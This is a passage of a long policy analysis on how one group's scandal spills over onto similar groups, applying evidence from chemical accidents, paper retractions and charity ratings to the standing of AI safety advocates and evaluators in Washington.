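Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, examined how American chemical companies' share prices changed when another company had an accident. They found 359 possible accidents in newspapers from 1980 to 2000 and kept 92, dropping those that had missing details, injured nobody or coincided with other company news. They then compared other companies' share prices in the five days after each accident with the prices they would normally have expected, using a sample of 735 companies with chemical operations.

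A typical accident in the study injured three or four workers and cost the company responsible about 1.4 per cent of its market value. Another company in the same industry lost 0.15 per cent, roughly a tenth as much. If a worker died, the responsible company lost a further 2.6 per cent and the other company a further 0.83 per cent, which brought the other company's total loss to about a quarter of the responsible company's.

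Scientific journals provide a larger test. They retract about one paper in ten thousand, usually because the results are wrong or fraudulent. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) started with 1,104 retracted biomedical papers and used a similarity measure from PubMed, a database of medical research, to find about 60,000 others on nearly the same subjects. The measure relies on keywords assigned by professional indexers, so it does not depend on who cites whom. The comparison group was 110,000 papers that had appeared next to the related ones in the same journal issues.

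After a retraction, the retracted paper received 69 per cent fewer citations than it otherwise would have, and similar papers received just under 6 per cent fewer. Before the retraction, there was no sign of a citation gap between the similar papers and the comparison papers. The gap appeared afterwards and kept growing over the years studied.

Each neighbour's percentage loss of citations was about a tenth as large as the retracted paper's, but each retracted paper had about 60 neighbours. If the neighbours were cited about as often as the retracted paper, together they lost roughly five times as many citations as it did. The same could be true of AI safety groups, with most of the harm from one group's dishonesty falling on the others.

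The same average can also result from very different reactions. Citations could fall by 6 per cent because every scientist cites the field slightly less, or because one in seventeen abandons it. Tidewell could easily cope if every office became slightly less receptive, but losing one office in seventeen would be much worse if that office belonged to the chair of the committee handling its bill.

### Resemblance and fraud

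Companies with a plant in the same narrow line of business as the one that had the accident did 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points worse than other chemical companies. When a scientific paper was retracted, the damage was also concentrated in the papers most similar to it.

*The Career Effects of Scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2015) found that when a scientist had to retract a paper, citations to their earlier, unretracted papers fell by 10 per cent. That is less than twice the loss another study found for papers on the same subject by unconnected scientists, even though a shared author is a closer tie than a shared subject. The ratio is rough because the two studies used different comparison groups, but it suggests that when one AI safety group is disgraced, a group that has never dealt with it could suffer a good part of the damage that a group with the same founder would.

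The effect on neighbouring papers also depended on the reason for the retraction. Some retractions leave the findings intact, for example when a publisher prints an article twice by mistake or two institutions dispute who owns the research materials. Papers retracted for such reasons still lost 38 per cent of their citations, but their neighbours had no measurable loss. Neighbours lost 8.7 per cent when the retraction put the findings in doubt and 6.2 per cent when it showed them to be worthless, a difference that could be due to chance.

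Azoulay and colleagues found that plagiarism, which is dishonest but doesn't make the findings less sound, did no general damage to a field. Scientists apparently thought it reflected only on the person who copied. By the same reasoning, an office that learns that one group's director inflated travel expenses would have little reason to doubt another group's figures on AI accidents.

When the findings were worthless, however, fraud hurt neighbouring papers much more than honest mistakes did, even though the findings were equally useless in both cases. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that scientists avoided the field partly to protect their own reputations. In support of this, they found that scientists in industry, who presumably care less about academic status, reacted much less than those in universities. Another possible explanation is that one fraud makes readers wonder whether others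 in the field have cheated too.

If concern for status explains some of the reaction, that would fit the idea that an office may keep using a group's briefings but avoid endorsing the group in public. The staffer who reads a briefing mainly needs the information to be right, as an industrial scientist does, whereas an MP's endorsement is visible to everyone, like an academic's citations.

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Post-Scandal Apologies From Nonprofit and Commercial Organizations* (Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues, 2022) reports that the public penalises a non-profit more severely than a business for the same transgression. A disgraced AI safety group may therefore lose more standing than a chemical company would for the same offence. This finding concerns the guilty organisation and does not show how much of the extra anger spreads to other AI safety groups.

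### After a catastrophe

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King excluded it from the 92 accidents they studied because it was so extreme, but used it to divide their study period. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 per cent of their value. In the five years after Bhopal, an average accident cost them about 1.1 per cent. From 1990, after the industry had adopted a joint safety programme, the loss was negligible.

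So the same kind of accident did nearly four times as much damage to uninvolved companies once people had a catastrophe in mind. A manager at Monsanto complained that minor spills had become front-page news. Insurers reportedly became reluctant to cover any business involving chemicals, even businesses that posed no danger to the public. If a shock such as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX affects AI safety groups in this way, a small blunder soon afterwards would harm them more than the same blunder would have a year earlier.

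The estimate for the years before Bhopal is shaky because only about 4 per cent of the observations come from that period, so it must rest on a handful of accidents. The evidence that losses fell after 1990 is better, because 79 per cent of the observations come from those years.

People may also read more into a mishap when the activity is unfamiliar, a point for which Barnett and King cite work by Slovic and Weber. A train crash can kill many people without changing how the public sees railways, because people understand trains and know that they sometimes crash. A small incident at a nuclear waste store may cause much more alarm because it looks like a warning of something worse. Most legislators know much less about AI safety groups than about trade unions or farmers' associations. They may therefore treat one bad AI safety group as evidence about the whole field, whereas one corrupt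 union official would only confirm what they already knew about unions.

### Who knows about the tie?

Charity Navigator, an American website started in 2002, gives charities between zero and four stars based on their public tax returns. Each charity's page also listed similar charities with their ratings, so a donor looking up one homeless shelter could see how others scored.

Grant and Potoski (2013), in *Collective Reputations Affect Donations to Charities*, tested whether a charity's income depended on the quality of its peers, which they defined as charities with the same kind of mission in the same state. Their data covered 3,120 charities in 346 groups from 1993 to 2008. When the average published rating of a charity's peers rose or fell by one star, its own donations rose or fell by about 3.6 per cent.

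They also used public tax returns to calculate the stars that charities would have received before the website rated them. These unpublished ratings had no such effect. Although anyone could have looked up the peers' accounts, the connection made no difference to donations until a popular website displayed it.

It is less clear whether charities or donors changed their behaviour. The final version of *Collective Reputations Affect Donations to Nonprofits* (Grant and Potoski, 2015), which covers 3,413 charities, concludes that charities had apparently adjusted their fundraising in response to the ratings and that donors had not reacted. But in a summary for a professional association, Potoski (2015) wrote that donors give more when they learn that a charity's peers are doing better. The published article's conclusion matters for AI safety groups because it means that a charity can lose income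 through its peers without any donor thinking less of it. Tidewell, embarrassed by an ally's scandal, might write to fewer offices and get fewer meetings, even if none of the offices had heard about the scandal.

A later study, *The Effect of Peer Ratings on Nonprofit Contributions* (Pela, 2024), found the opposite relationship among 448 charities in 117 local groups between 2000 and 2010. It compared charities whose peers had scored just enough to gain a star with charities whose peers had just missed one. Charities received lower contributions when a peer had reached three or four stars. We would expect this if donors choose between similar charities and give to the one that looks best. But Pela had difficulty confirming an assumption the method requires and doubts that the peers' ratings caused the difference.

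One group's scandal may hurt similar groups or help them. Donors who hear of a scandal at one homeless shelter may trust all shelters less, or they may give their money to another shelter instead. Grant and Potoski mention one case in which trust seems to have fallen more widely. After the allegations of mismanagement against the charity run by Greg Mortenson, author of *Three Cups of Tea*, similar international development charities had trouble raising money too. Similarly, if Northgate is disgraced, a staffer with one hour for AI may spend it on another subject or with Tidewell instead.

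An experiment on citizens bears more directly on the worry about funders. *Reputation spillover effects from grant‐providing institutions* tested whether people's willingness to support a non-profit depended on who had given it a grant. Knowing only that the non-profit had received a grant made no difference, but knowing that the grant came from a particular foundation changed people's willingness to support it. The experiment found no such effect when the grant came from a prominent government department. AI safety groups depend heavily on foundations, so this suggests that their funders' names could matter to people who learn them. But saying that one would support a non-profit is much easier than giving it money, and citizens have fewer reasons than legislators to ask what a funder wants.

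### Can an innocent group set itself apart?

After Bhopal, executives of American chemical companies realised that a competitor's accident could hurt them however safe their own plants were. Their trade association responded with the Responsible Care programme, which took effect around 1990. Members had to tell communities near their plants about the risks and listen to residents' concerns. They gave thousands of plant tours, while the association spent millions on advertising and improved a centre that put emergency crews in touch with chemical experts.

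The programme seems to have limited the damage that an accident at a member company did to other companies. Before the programme, members' accidents hurt other companies more than non-members' accidents did. Afterwards, they hurt them no more than non-members' accidents did. But membership did not set a company apart when an accident happened elsewhere, as members' shares did no better than non-members'.

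Barnett and King think openness explains the change. A city manager who toured an Exxon plant said the visit had removed old fears, though not all scepticism. If neighbours and investors already understand what a plant does and what could go wrong, they learn little from a small accident. An AI safety group could similarly tell policymakers' offices in advance who funds it and which of its forecasts are most likely to be wrong.

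The industry may have repaired its reputation without becoming safer. No outside auditor checked whether members followed the programme's rules, and earlier research had found that they cut their pollution no faster than other companies. Memories of Bhopal were also fading by the 1990s, which could also explain the recovery in reputation. Barnett and King found no significant effect of time since the disaster when they added it to their calculations, but it is hard to separate the explanations with only one industry, one catastrophe and one programme.

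An individual reputation can give better protection than membership of a scheme. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* describes research by Jin, Jones, Lu and Uzzi on retracted papers with several authors. The most eminent tenth of authors lost hardly any citations to their other work, while the rest lost a significant number. Scientists may reasonably have thought that someone with a long record of sound research was less likely to be at fault, or they may have deferred to a famous name. Either way, if an eminent professor and Tidewell both sign a letter that turns out to contain a false claim, Tidewell should expect more of the blame.

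Size alone does not protect an organisation from being harmed by another's mistakes. Barnett and King cite research finding that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more of its value than the company making the recall did.

### Radical flanks

The evidence so far has concerned accidents, bad science and poor ratings. A movement's radical groups can also raise or lower support for its moderate ones, even if they have done nothing wrong by their own standards and are honest about what they want. This is called the radical flank effect.

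A movement's radical flank can help its moderates by making their demands look more reasonable and by drawing attention to a problem that legislators would otherwise ignore. Officials who fear the radicals may also prefer to settle with the moderates. But a radical flank can harm moderates if people assume that the whole movement wants what the radicals want, or come to dislike the cause itself. Opponents can also use the radicals as an excuse to refuse any concession. Before the First World War, British suffragettes broke windows and set fires while the much larger suffragist movement petitioned and lobbied for the same reform. Historians still disagree about whether the militants brought votes for women closer.

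Groups can be radical in their aims or in their methods. ControlAI has a radical aim, prohibiting superintelligence, but pursues it by briefing parliamentarians and drafting bills. A group that blocked a road to demand better safety tests would be using a radical method for a modest aim. A policymaker could easily find ControlAI's proposal unrealistic and still be happy to meet its staff, or fully agree with the road-blockers' demand and refuse to be seen with them.

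Whether a radical group helps or hurts moderate ones may depend on how many people can tell them apart. Suppose Northgate campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, while Tidewell still wants AI companies to report accidents. MPs who know the difference become 5 percentage points more likely to support Tidewell, because its proposal now looks mild. MPs who think the two groups are much the same become 10 points less likely to support it. If 80 of 100 MPs can tell the groups apart, Tidewell gains four supporters and loses two. If only 50 can, it gains two or three and loses five. With these invented numbers, Tidewell benefits only if more than two thirds of MPs know the difference.

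Tidewell can improve that proportion by publicly declining to support the ban. Because this may annoy Northgate and some of Tidewell's donors, it is better evidence of Tidewell's aims than a private assurance. If Tidewell signs Northgate's letters instead, an MP may reasonably suspect that accident reporting is only the first step towards a ban.

A similar contrast may have helped California's SB-53. It required less than SB-1047 would have, so it probably looked modest to anyone who remembered the earlier bill. But the governor's panel and office also shaped SB-53, so this one success can't show how much the contrast helped.

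### Why dishonesty is worse

If Northgate openly calls for a ban, an MP learns what Northgate wants but gains no reason to doubt Tidewell's figures on accidents. If Northgate gives the MP a false figure, the MP has reason to wonder where Tidewell gets its own, because the two groups may use the same experts or copy from the same report. Tidewell may even have repeated the false figure already. The retraction results fit this distinction, since papers lost citations when a related paper was retracted for unreliable findings, but not when the retracted paper's findings were still valid.

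A radical group can help moderate ones by contrast, because legislators often choose between proposals and a moderate proposal can benefit from having an extreme one beside it. But a group gets little credit for being more honest than a dishonest one, because legislators expect every group to tell the truth. Officials can also use the threat of a ban that a radical group demands to persuade a reluctant company to accept accident reporting, whereas a false statistic is no use to anyone once opponents have exposed it.

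There are exceptions on both sides. A radical group that exaggerates to frighten people is also dishonest, so Tidewell would have to worry about both its radicalism and its dishonesty. A group that harasses an MP's staff could lead the MP's office to stop meeting anyone who works on AI, however moderate. But Tidewell might gain if it found Northgate's error itself and warned the MP before the debate, because the MP would see it put accuracy ahead of an ally.

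### Would legislators react the same way?

The studies measured several kinds of decision, and each resembles a different choice that a legislator's office has to make.

| What happened nearby | Who reacted | Change for the innocent | Nearest choice in a legislator's office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical accident soon after Bhopal | Investors | −1.1% in share price | Betting on which groups will succeed |
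| Retraction of a similar paper with worthless findings | Scientists | −6.2% in citations | Repeating a group's evidence in public |
| Retraction of a paper by the same author | Scientists | −10% in citations | Using evidence from a discredited person's earlier work |
| Average rating of peers falls by one star | Charities, perhaps donors | −3.6% in donations | Giving time to one group among several |

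An accident can lower every company's share price because investors expect governments to regulate the whole industry. Some of the 1.1 per cent in the first row may therefore reflect how investors expected officials to react, even if the investors themselves thought the other companies were safe.

Governments have punished whole fields for the conduct of a few. The United States charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic waste because it couldn't tell which companies had dumped it. After the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang fabricated results on cloned human embryos, his government cut its investment in stem cell research for five years. Cases like these are easy to remember, but nobody keeps a list of scandals after which officials treated everyone else as before, so we can't tell how often the whole field suffers.

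Azoulay and colleagues have more systematic evidence about a public body, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which is the main American funder of medical research. After retractions, NIH funding in the affected fields fell even more sharply than the number of new papers. Officials may have withdrawn support from innocent scientists, but the study counted grants to people who later published in the field, so the total would also have fallen if scientists had simply chosen to move to other subjects.

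These figures may all exaggerate the usual effect. Barnett and King chose an industry that had set up a programme to recover from a famous crisis. Journals also tend to favour studies that find an effect, so studies in which a scandal did not harm others are harder to find. The retraction study is less open to this objection because it covered more than a thousand cases, many of them obscure, and reported which kinds did not harm others.

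The 6 per cent fall in citations gives a rough idea of what a moderate spillover would mean for an advocacy group. In the earlier example, Tidewell lost 36 per cent of its fifteen supporters when its rates of meetings and support each fell by a fifth. If each rate fell by 6 per cent instead, it would lose 12 per cent, or between one and two supporters. Offices need not react exactly as biomedical researchers do. The effect could be larger, because offices have less time to find out who was to blame and have opponents who will remind them of the scandal. It could also be smaller, because they hear about far fewer of the ties between groups than a scientist does about the ties between papers in the same field.

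### An experiment on staffers

Researchers could test this directly on the people who decide which groups get a meeting. *More than Mere Access* recruited 436 congressional staffers to read about an imaginary request, so a sample of about 400 is realistic. Each staffer would read short profiles of eight invented groups, each requesting a meeting about a bill on reporting AI accidents.

The profiles would differ at random in what an associated group had done. It would have done nothing notable, given a legislator a false figure, taken money from a donor later convicted of fraud in an unrelated business, campaigned peacefully for a ban on superintelligence, or blocked the entrance to a data centre. The tie between the groups would also vary, from sharing a main donor to signing a joint letter to only working on the same problem. Half the profiles would mention that the group asking for the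 meeting had already given the office two accurate briefings.

For each profile, the staffer would estimate the chance that the group's summary of the bill was accurate, decide whether to offer a meeting, and say whether the member should publicly support the group. These answers would measure credibility, access and willingness to be associated with the group separately. If staffers reason mainly from evidence, the false figure should reduce their trust in the summary, but the donor's fraud should barely affect it. If they fear guilt by association, the donor's fraud should still make them advise against public support. The campaign for a ban is the most interesting case because it could make the group asking for the meeting look either more reasonable or more suspect.

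The number of answers matters as much as the wording. Suppose half of staffers would normally offer a meeting. To have a good chance (80 per cent) of detecting a change of *d*, expressed as a proportion, researchers need about

*n* = 4 / *d*²

answers for each version. A fall from 50 to 40 per cent requires 400 answers per version, and a fall from 50 to 45 requires 1,600. If 436 staffers each read only one profile and the researchers compared two versions, they could reliably detect only a change of 13 or 14 points. With eight profiles each, 400 staffers would give 3,200 answers, or 640 for each of the five kinds of conduct. That would be enough to detect a change of about 8 points, which is still larger than most of the spillovers in science and charity. A larger sample or a finer scale for the answers would help.

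Staffers risk nothing by turning away an invented group, so a second study should use real requests. A willing AI safety group could email state legislators and, in a random half of the messages, mention a true fact about its allies, such as its membership in a coalition that includes supporters of a ban. Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, and a study of that size could detect a change of 3 or 4 percentage points in the share offering a meeting. A study that emailed every office in the US House of Representatives would be only about as sensitive as the small survey. The researchers could not ethically invent a scandal or spread allegations about a real group, so the emails could test only ties that the group was willing to disclose.

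Both studies would tell staffers about the tie, but many would otherwise never hear of it. The researchers should therefore first ask staffers which funders and allies they associate with real AI safety groups. If learning about a tie reduces the chance of a meeting by 10 percentage points but only one office in five knows about it, the group loses 2 points on average. It would lose all 10 if every office learned of the tie from a newspaper article.

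## Have ties to effective altruism and Anthropic cost AI safety groups influence in Washington?

Nobody has tested this question experimentally, so the best evidence comes from groups whose ties became news. This has happened to AI safety groups in Washington several times since 2022, and they seem to have kept most of their access. The clearest damage came in September 2026, when some White House officials regarded the organisations that test AI models as too close to the companies that build them.

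### After FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the best-known donor in effective altruism when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Scribner (2026) writes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the conviction damaged the whole movement's reputation.

Bankman-Fried had also funded Guarding Against Pandemics, a group run by his brother that pressed Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars on preparing for the next pandemic. The group lost its main source of money when FTX failed, so it would have struggled to keep lobbying even if congressional offices had still welcomed it. Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act a month later as part of a spending bill. The scandal had evidently not stopped Congress from legislating on pandemics, but legislators had written much of the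 Act before FTX failed, and it provided far less money than the group had wanted. Nobody seems to have asked the offices the group had visited whether they became warier of other advocates.

Another funder with EA ties still found willing recipients. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the think tank RAND $5.5 million for research on the risks of advanced AI, and in May it gave another $10 million for biosecurity. Politico reported both grants that October in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The Center for AI Policy also started lobbying Congress in the summer of 2023. But ChatGPT was released the same month FTX collapsed, and demand for advice on AI then grew so quickly that it could have hidden a sizeable loss of trust.

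### The Horizon fellows

The Politico article was mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. American law allows this. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022.

Three senators were then leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI developers. Fellows are members of a senator's staff, with whom an advocate may spend months trying to get a half-hour meeting.

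Critics saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior officers sat on Anthropic's board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funders had an interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for licences that only a few large companies could obtain.

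Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI or direct fellows to particular offices. He did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. According to a 2022 Open Philanthropy document, the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, and it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview.

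The offices did not disown their fellows. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said senior aides supervised the fellow's work, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full time. About two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some of these may predate Politico's article, so the count does not rule out harm from the publicity.

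Senator Jim Banks was one of the Republicans who hosted a fellow. In August 2025, he introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China, but Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had helped to shape his bill. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it took no policy positions and that host organisations directed the fellows' work.

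The accusation lasted, though. The Examiner repeated Stretton's 2023 remarks almost word for word, along with the details of Horizon's first grant. Once a reporter has documented a tie, later reporters can easily reuse it.

The 2023 publicity is harder to link to the defeat of any particular policy. Blumenthal's licensing plan did not become law, but some people in the network that critics accused of promoting it opposed it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing four months before the article appeared.

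### Suspicion among Republicans

Republicans may have become hostile to AI safety because of its work with the Biden administration. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and Jeff Alstott, a leading scientist at RAND, had both worked in Biden's White House. According to the Examiner, Matheny told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an executive action due the following week. Republicans who opposed Biden's AI policies could easily conclude that AI safety was a Democratic project.

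In June 2025, the Trump administration changed the name of the government's AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The change is consistent with the view that ties to effective altruism and Anthropic cost safety groups influence, but Lutnick's complaint did not mention anyone's donors, and new administrations often reverse their predecessors' policies regardless of who advised on them.

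The name change also mattered less than it first seemed. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that less than a year later, the administration gave the same centre the job of reviewing new models, after officials became alarmed by how well AI could find security flaws.

Many Republicans outside the administration had never shared its view. When Congress considered the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she would have voted against the bill if she had known the moratorium was in it. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote an open letter urging the US Senate to remove the moratorium. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes both responses. Greene objected that the moratorium violated states' rights, a reason unrelated to effective altruism.

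The Center for AI Policy claimed in 2025, while asking for donations, that press coverage had turned friendly, but the friendliness did not last. That October, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some safety advocates were acting in their own interests or those of billionaires behind the scenes. In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Zeff (2025) reports that AI safety groups called the allegations an attempt to intimidate critics.

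### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced in a series of posts on X that he was resigning from Anthropic over concerns about irresponsible AI development (Associated Press, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He said that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Coxon had also given up his shares to leave, which made it harder to dismiss him as a promoter of the company (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026).

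Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, quotes Amodei's fear that AI models might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Amodei also wanted every leading company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge, and Elon Musk said people should believe the warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI.

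The administration soon responded. On 14 September, President Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". A Defense Department account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks, who had left the AI post by then but still advised Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organisations.

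*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) explains why effective altruism was a convenient target. In a 2024 survey, 70 per cent of the movement's members placed themselves on the left, and most were young, white, male and highly educated. Some had called for open borders. An official who attacked the movement could therefore appeal to conservatives without arguing about whether advanced AI was dangerous.

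Other critics focused on money. Kevin Bass, a commentator on X, called for a congressional investigation of what he called the "Anthropic Network". Crozier (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warned about AI.

Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) alleged, citing unnamed sources, that a public relations firm with many AI safety clients had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had said he was not working with any outside organisation. If true, the allegation would be more damaging than the charge that Coxon had sympathetic friends, because it would cast doubt on his honesty, but it would not show that his warning was wrong.

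### The critics' best case

Much of the September campaign was name-calling, but the critics also made a serious argument that does not depend on anyone being corrupt. They say the same few donors and the same small community support both the AI companies and the groups that check them, and that outsiders often cannot see the connections.

Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any profit from his investment in Anthropic would go to philanthropy. His promise answers the charge that he wants to enrich himself, but it may create a conflict of interest for the groups he funds. Bass (2026) estimates that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, held about $500 million of Anthropic stock in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion some 16 months later. If that is roughly right, the groups it supports can expect larger grants when Anthropic does well, which would give them a reason to go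 easy on the company even if no donor asked them to.

Bass overstates the point by saying that METR is on Anthropic's payroll. METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, and a foundation that owns shares in a company can make grants the company would dislike. But an evaluator can depend on a company's success without receiving anything from it directly.

People also move between these organisations. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that test AI or study how to test it. The head of one member, Guidelight, had advised OpenAI, worked at a Georgetown research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, and run the AI programme at a philanthropic group close to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman found many similar careers among the members' staff.

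METR has especially awkward connections. It investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that Christiano joined only after the investigation had ended. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises this candour but argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that Anthropic can take away METR's access at any time.

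The evaluators' own rules leave gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the Forum's standard allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Its checks on employment also miss recent jobs and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore satisfy the rules while assessing a company they hope to work for next year.

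Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and their investors' charities funded the organisations that inspected them. METR uses a similar test in its conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. By that standard, perceptions matter even if every evaluator is honest.

Defenders reply that AI research has always been a small field and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well placed to test those companies' models. The obvious alternatives are not clearly more independent. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in September to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, while admitting that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture may have no connection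 to effective altruism, but it takes money directly from the company it evaluates, which METR says it does not do.

An evaluator's findings can't easily settle the argument either. In November, METR estimated that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year. People who trust METR saw this as a warning, but someone who thinks talk of danger is marketing could see it as free advertising for Anthropic.

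### Who spread the attack?

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article for the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) tried to trace where the attacks came from. Using keyword searches and AI tools, Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X and identified dozens of accounts promoting the story. Johnston sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law could take the place of new regulation.

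Versions of these arguments had long circulated, but all nine became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry, the White House or political operatives working for them. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Leading the Future, a political fund that the firm helped to finance; and Innovation Council Action, which campaigns against strict AI rules. Johnston concluded that the critics' accusation of a well-funded influence campaign applied equally to the critics.

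Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. Some of the busiest critics also had no known ties to the industry. A few were on the left and dismissed fears about AI as industry hype.

Johnston also founded the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies, so the article defends Johnston's own side of the dispute. Johnston decided which posts counted as attacks and which accounts to include. The method can show that industry-linked accounts were prominent, but not that they persuaded anyone or that the attack would have faded without them. Accounts can also post similar things on the same day because they have read the same news.

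Later reporting supported one of the links. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) state in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that Innovation Council Action's directors include executives at Sacks's investment firm. Months before Coxon resigned, the group had announced plans to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the midterms, with Sacks's blessing, according to *AI populism's safety problem*. Sacks was therefore accusing EA-linked organisations of running a coordinated campaign while people at his own firm were helping to direct one. Both articles appeared in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, so readers who distrust Sacks's critics can also point to their funding.

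An accusation's truth doesn't depend on who spreads it. If an industry lobbyist points out that an evaluator's donor owns shares in Anthropic, an official should still want to know about the shares. Johnston's findings are more useful for working out why the attack came when it did and whether safety groups could have avoided it.

### What the evaluators lost

The best evidence of lost influence concerns METR and similar organisations. Curi reported on 18 September that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing safety and testing groups too closely tied to the top AI companies. Their confidence mattered then because the White House wanted the industry to police itself, and somebody had to choose the evaluators. Other candidates included businesses such as Booz Allen, a defence contractor that already evaluates AI for its clients. One former Trump adviser suggested the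 programmer John Carmack.

According to Curi, these officials objected mainly to evaluators' ties with AI companies. The evaluators' critics also brought up effective altruism, but METR could cut every link with the movement and still employ former Anthropic staff, and an evaluator with no industry experience could still offend the administration by taking money from Coefficient Giving.

Anthropic and OpenAI went on choosing METR as an evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that OpenAI gave them less access than Altman had promised. That shortfall affected the whole programme, so METR's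 reputation is unlikely to have caused it.

These contracts show that the attacks did not make METR too controversial for AI companies to work with. But the contracts do little to reassure critics, who complain that companies choose evaluators they are comfortable with. An evaluator needs companies to give it access, but its reports are useful to the government only if officials believe them.

A formal ban would be a more serious loss, but so far it is only a possibility. In November 2026, a second-hand account described draft conditions that would exclude evaluators whose funders had ties to AI companies. Such a rule could disqualify an organisation because its donor owned Anthropic shares, however good its work was. No such draft appears to be public, and it is unclear who wrote it or whether anyone with authority supports it.

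The evaluators' own published conditions are milder. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They said AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment that depends on the findings. They also asked evaluators to disclose and reduce potential conflicts of interest. These conditions would not automatically exclude an evaluator because its donor had invested in an AI company. A government that shared Bak-Coleman's concerns could easily set stricter conditions.

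There is much less evidence from Congress. Johnston says the attacks influenced several politicians, but a politician who repeats a slogan may have already agreed with it. No congressional office has publicly said that it stopped meeting a safety group because of the group's donors, but an office would have little reason to announce this and could just stop answering emails.

### Public concern and the midterms

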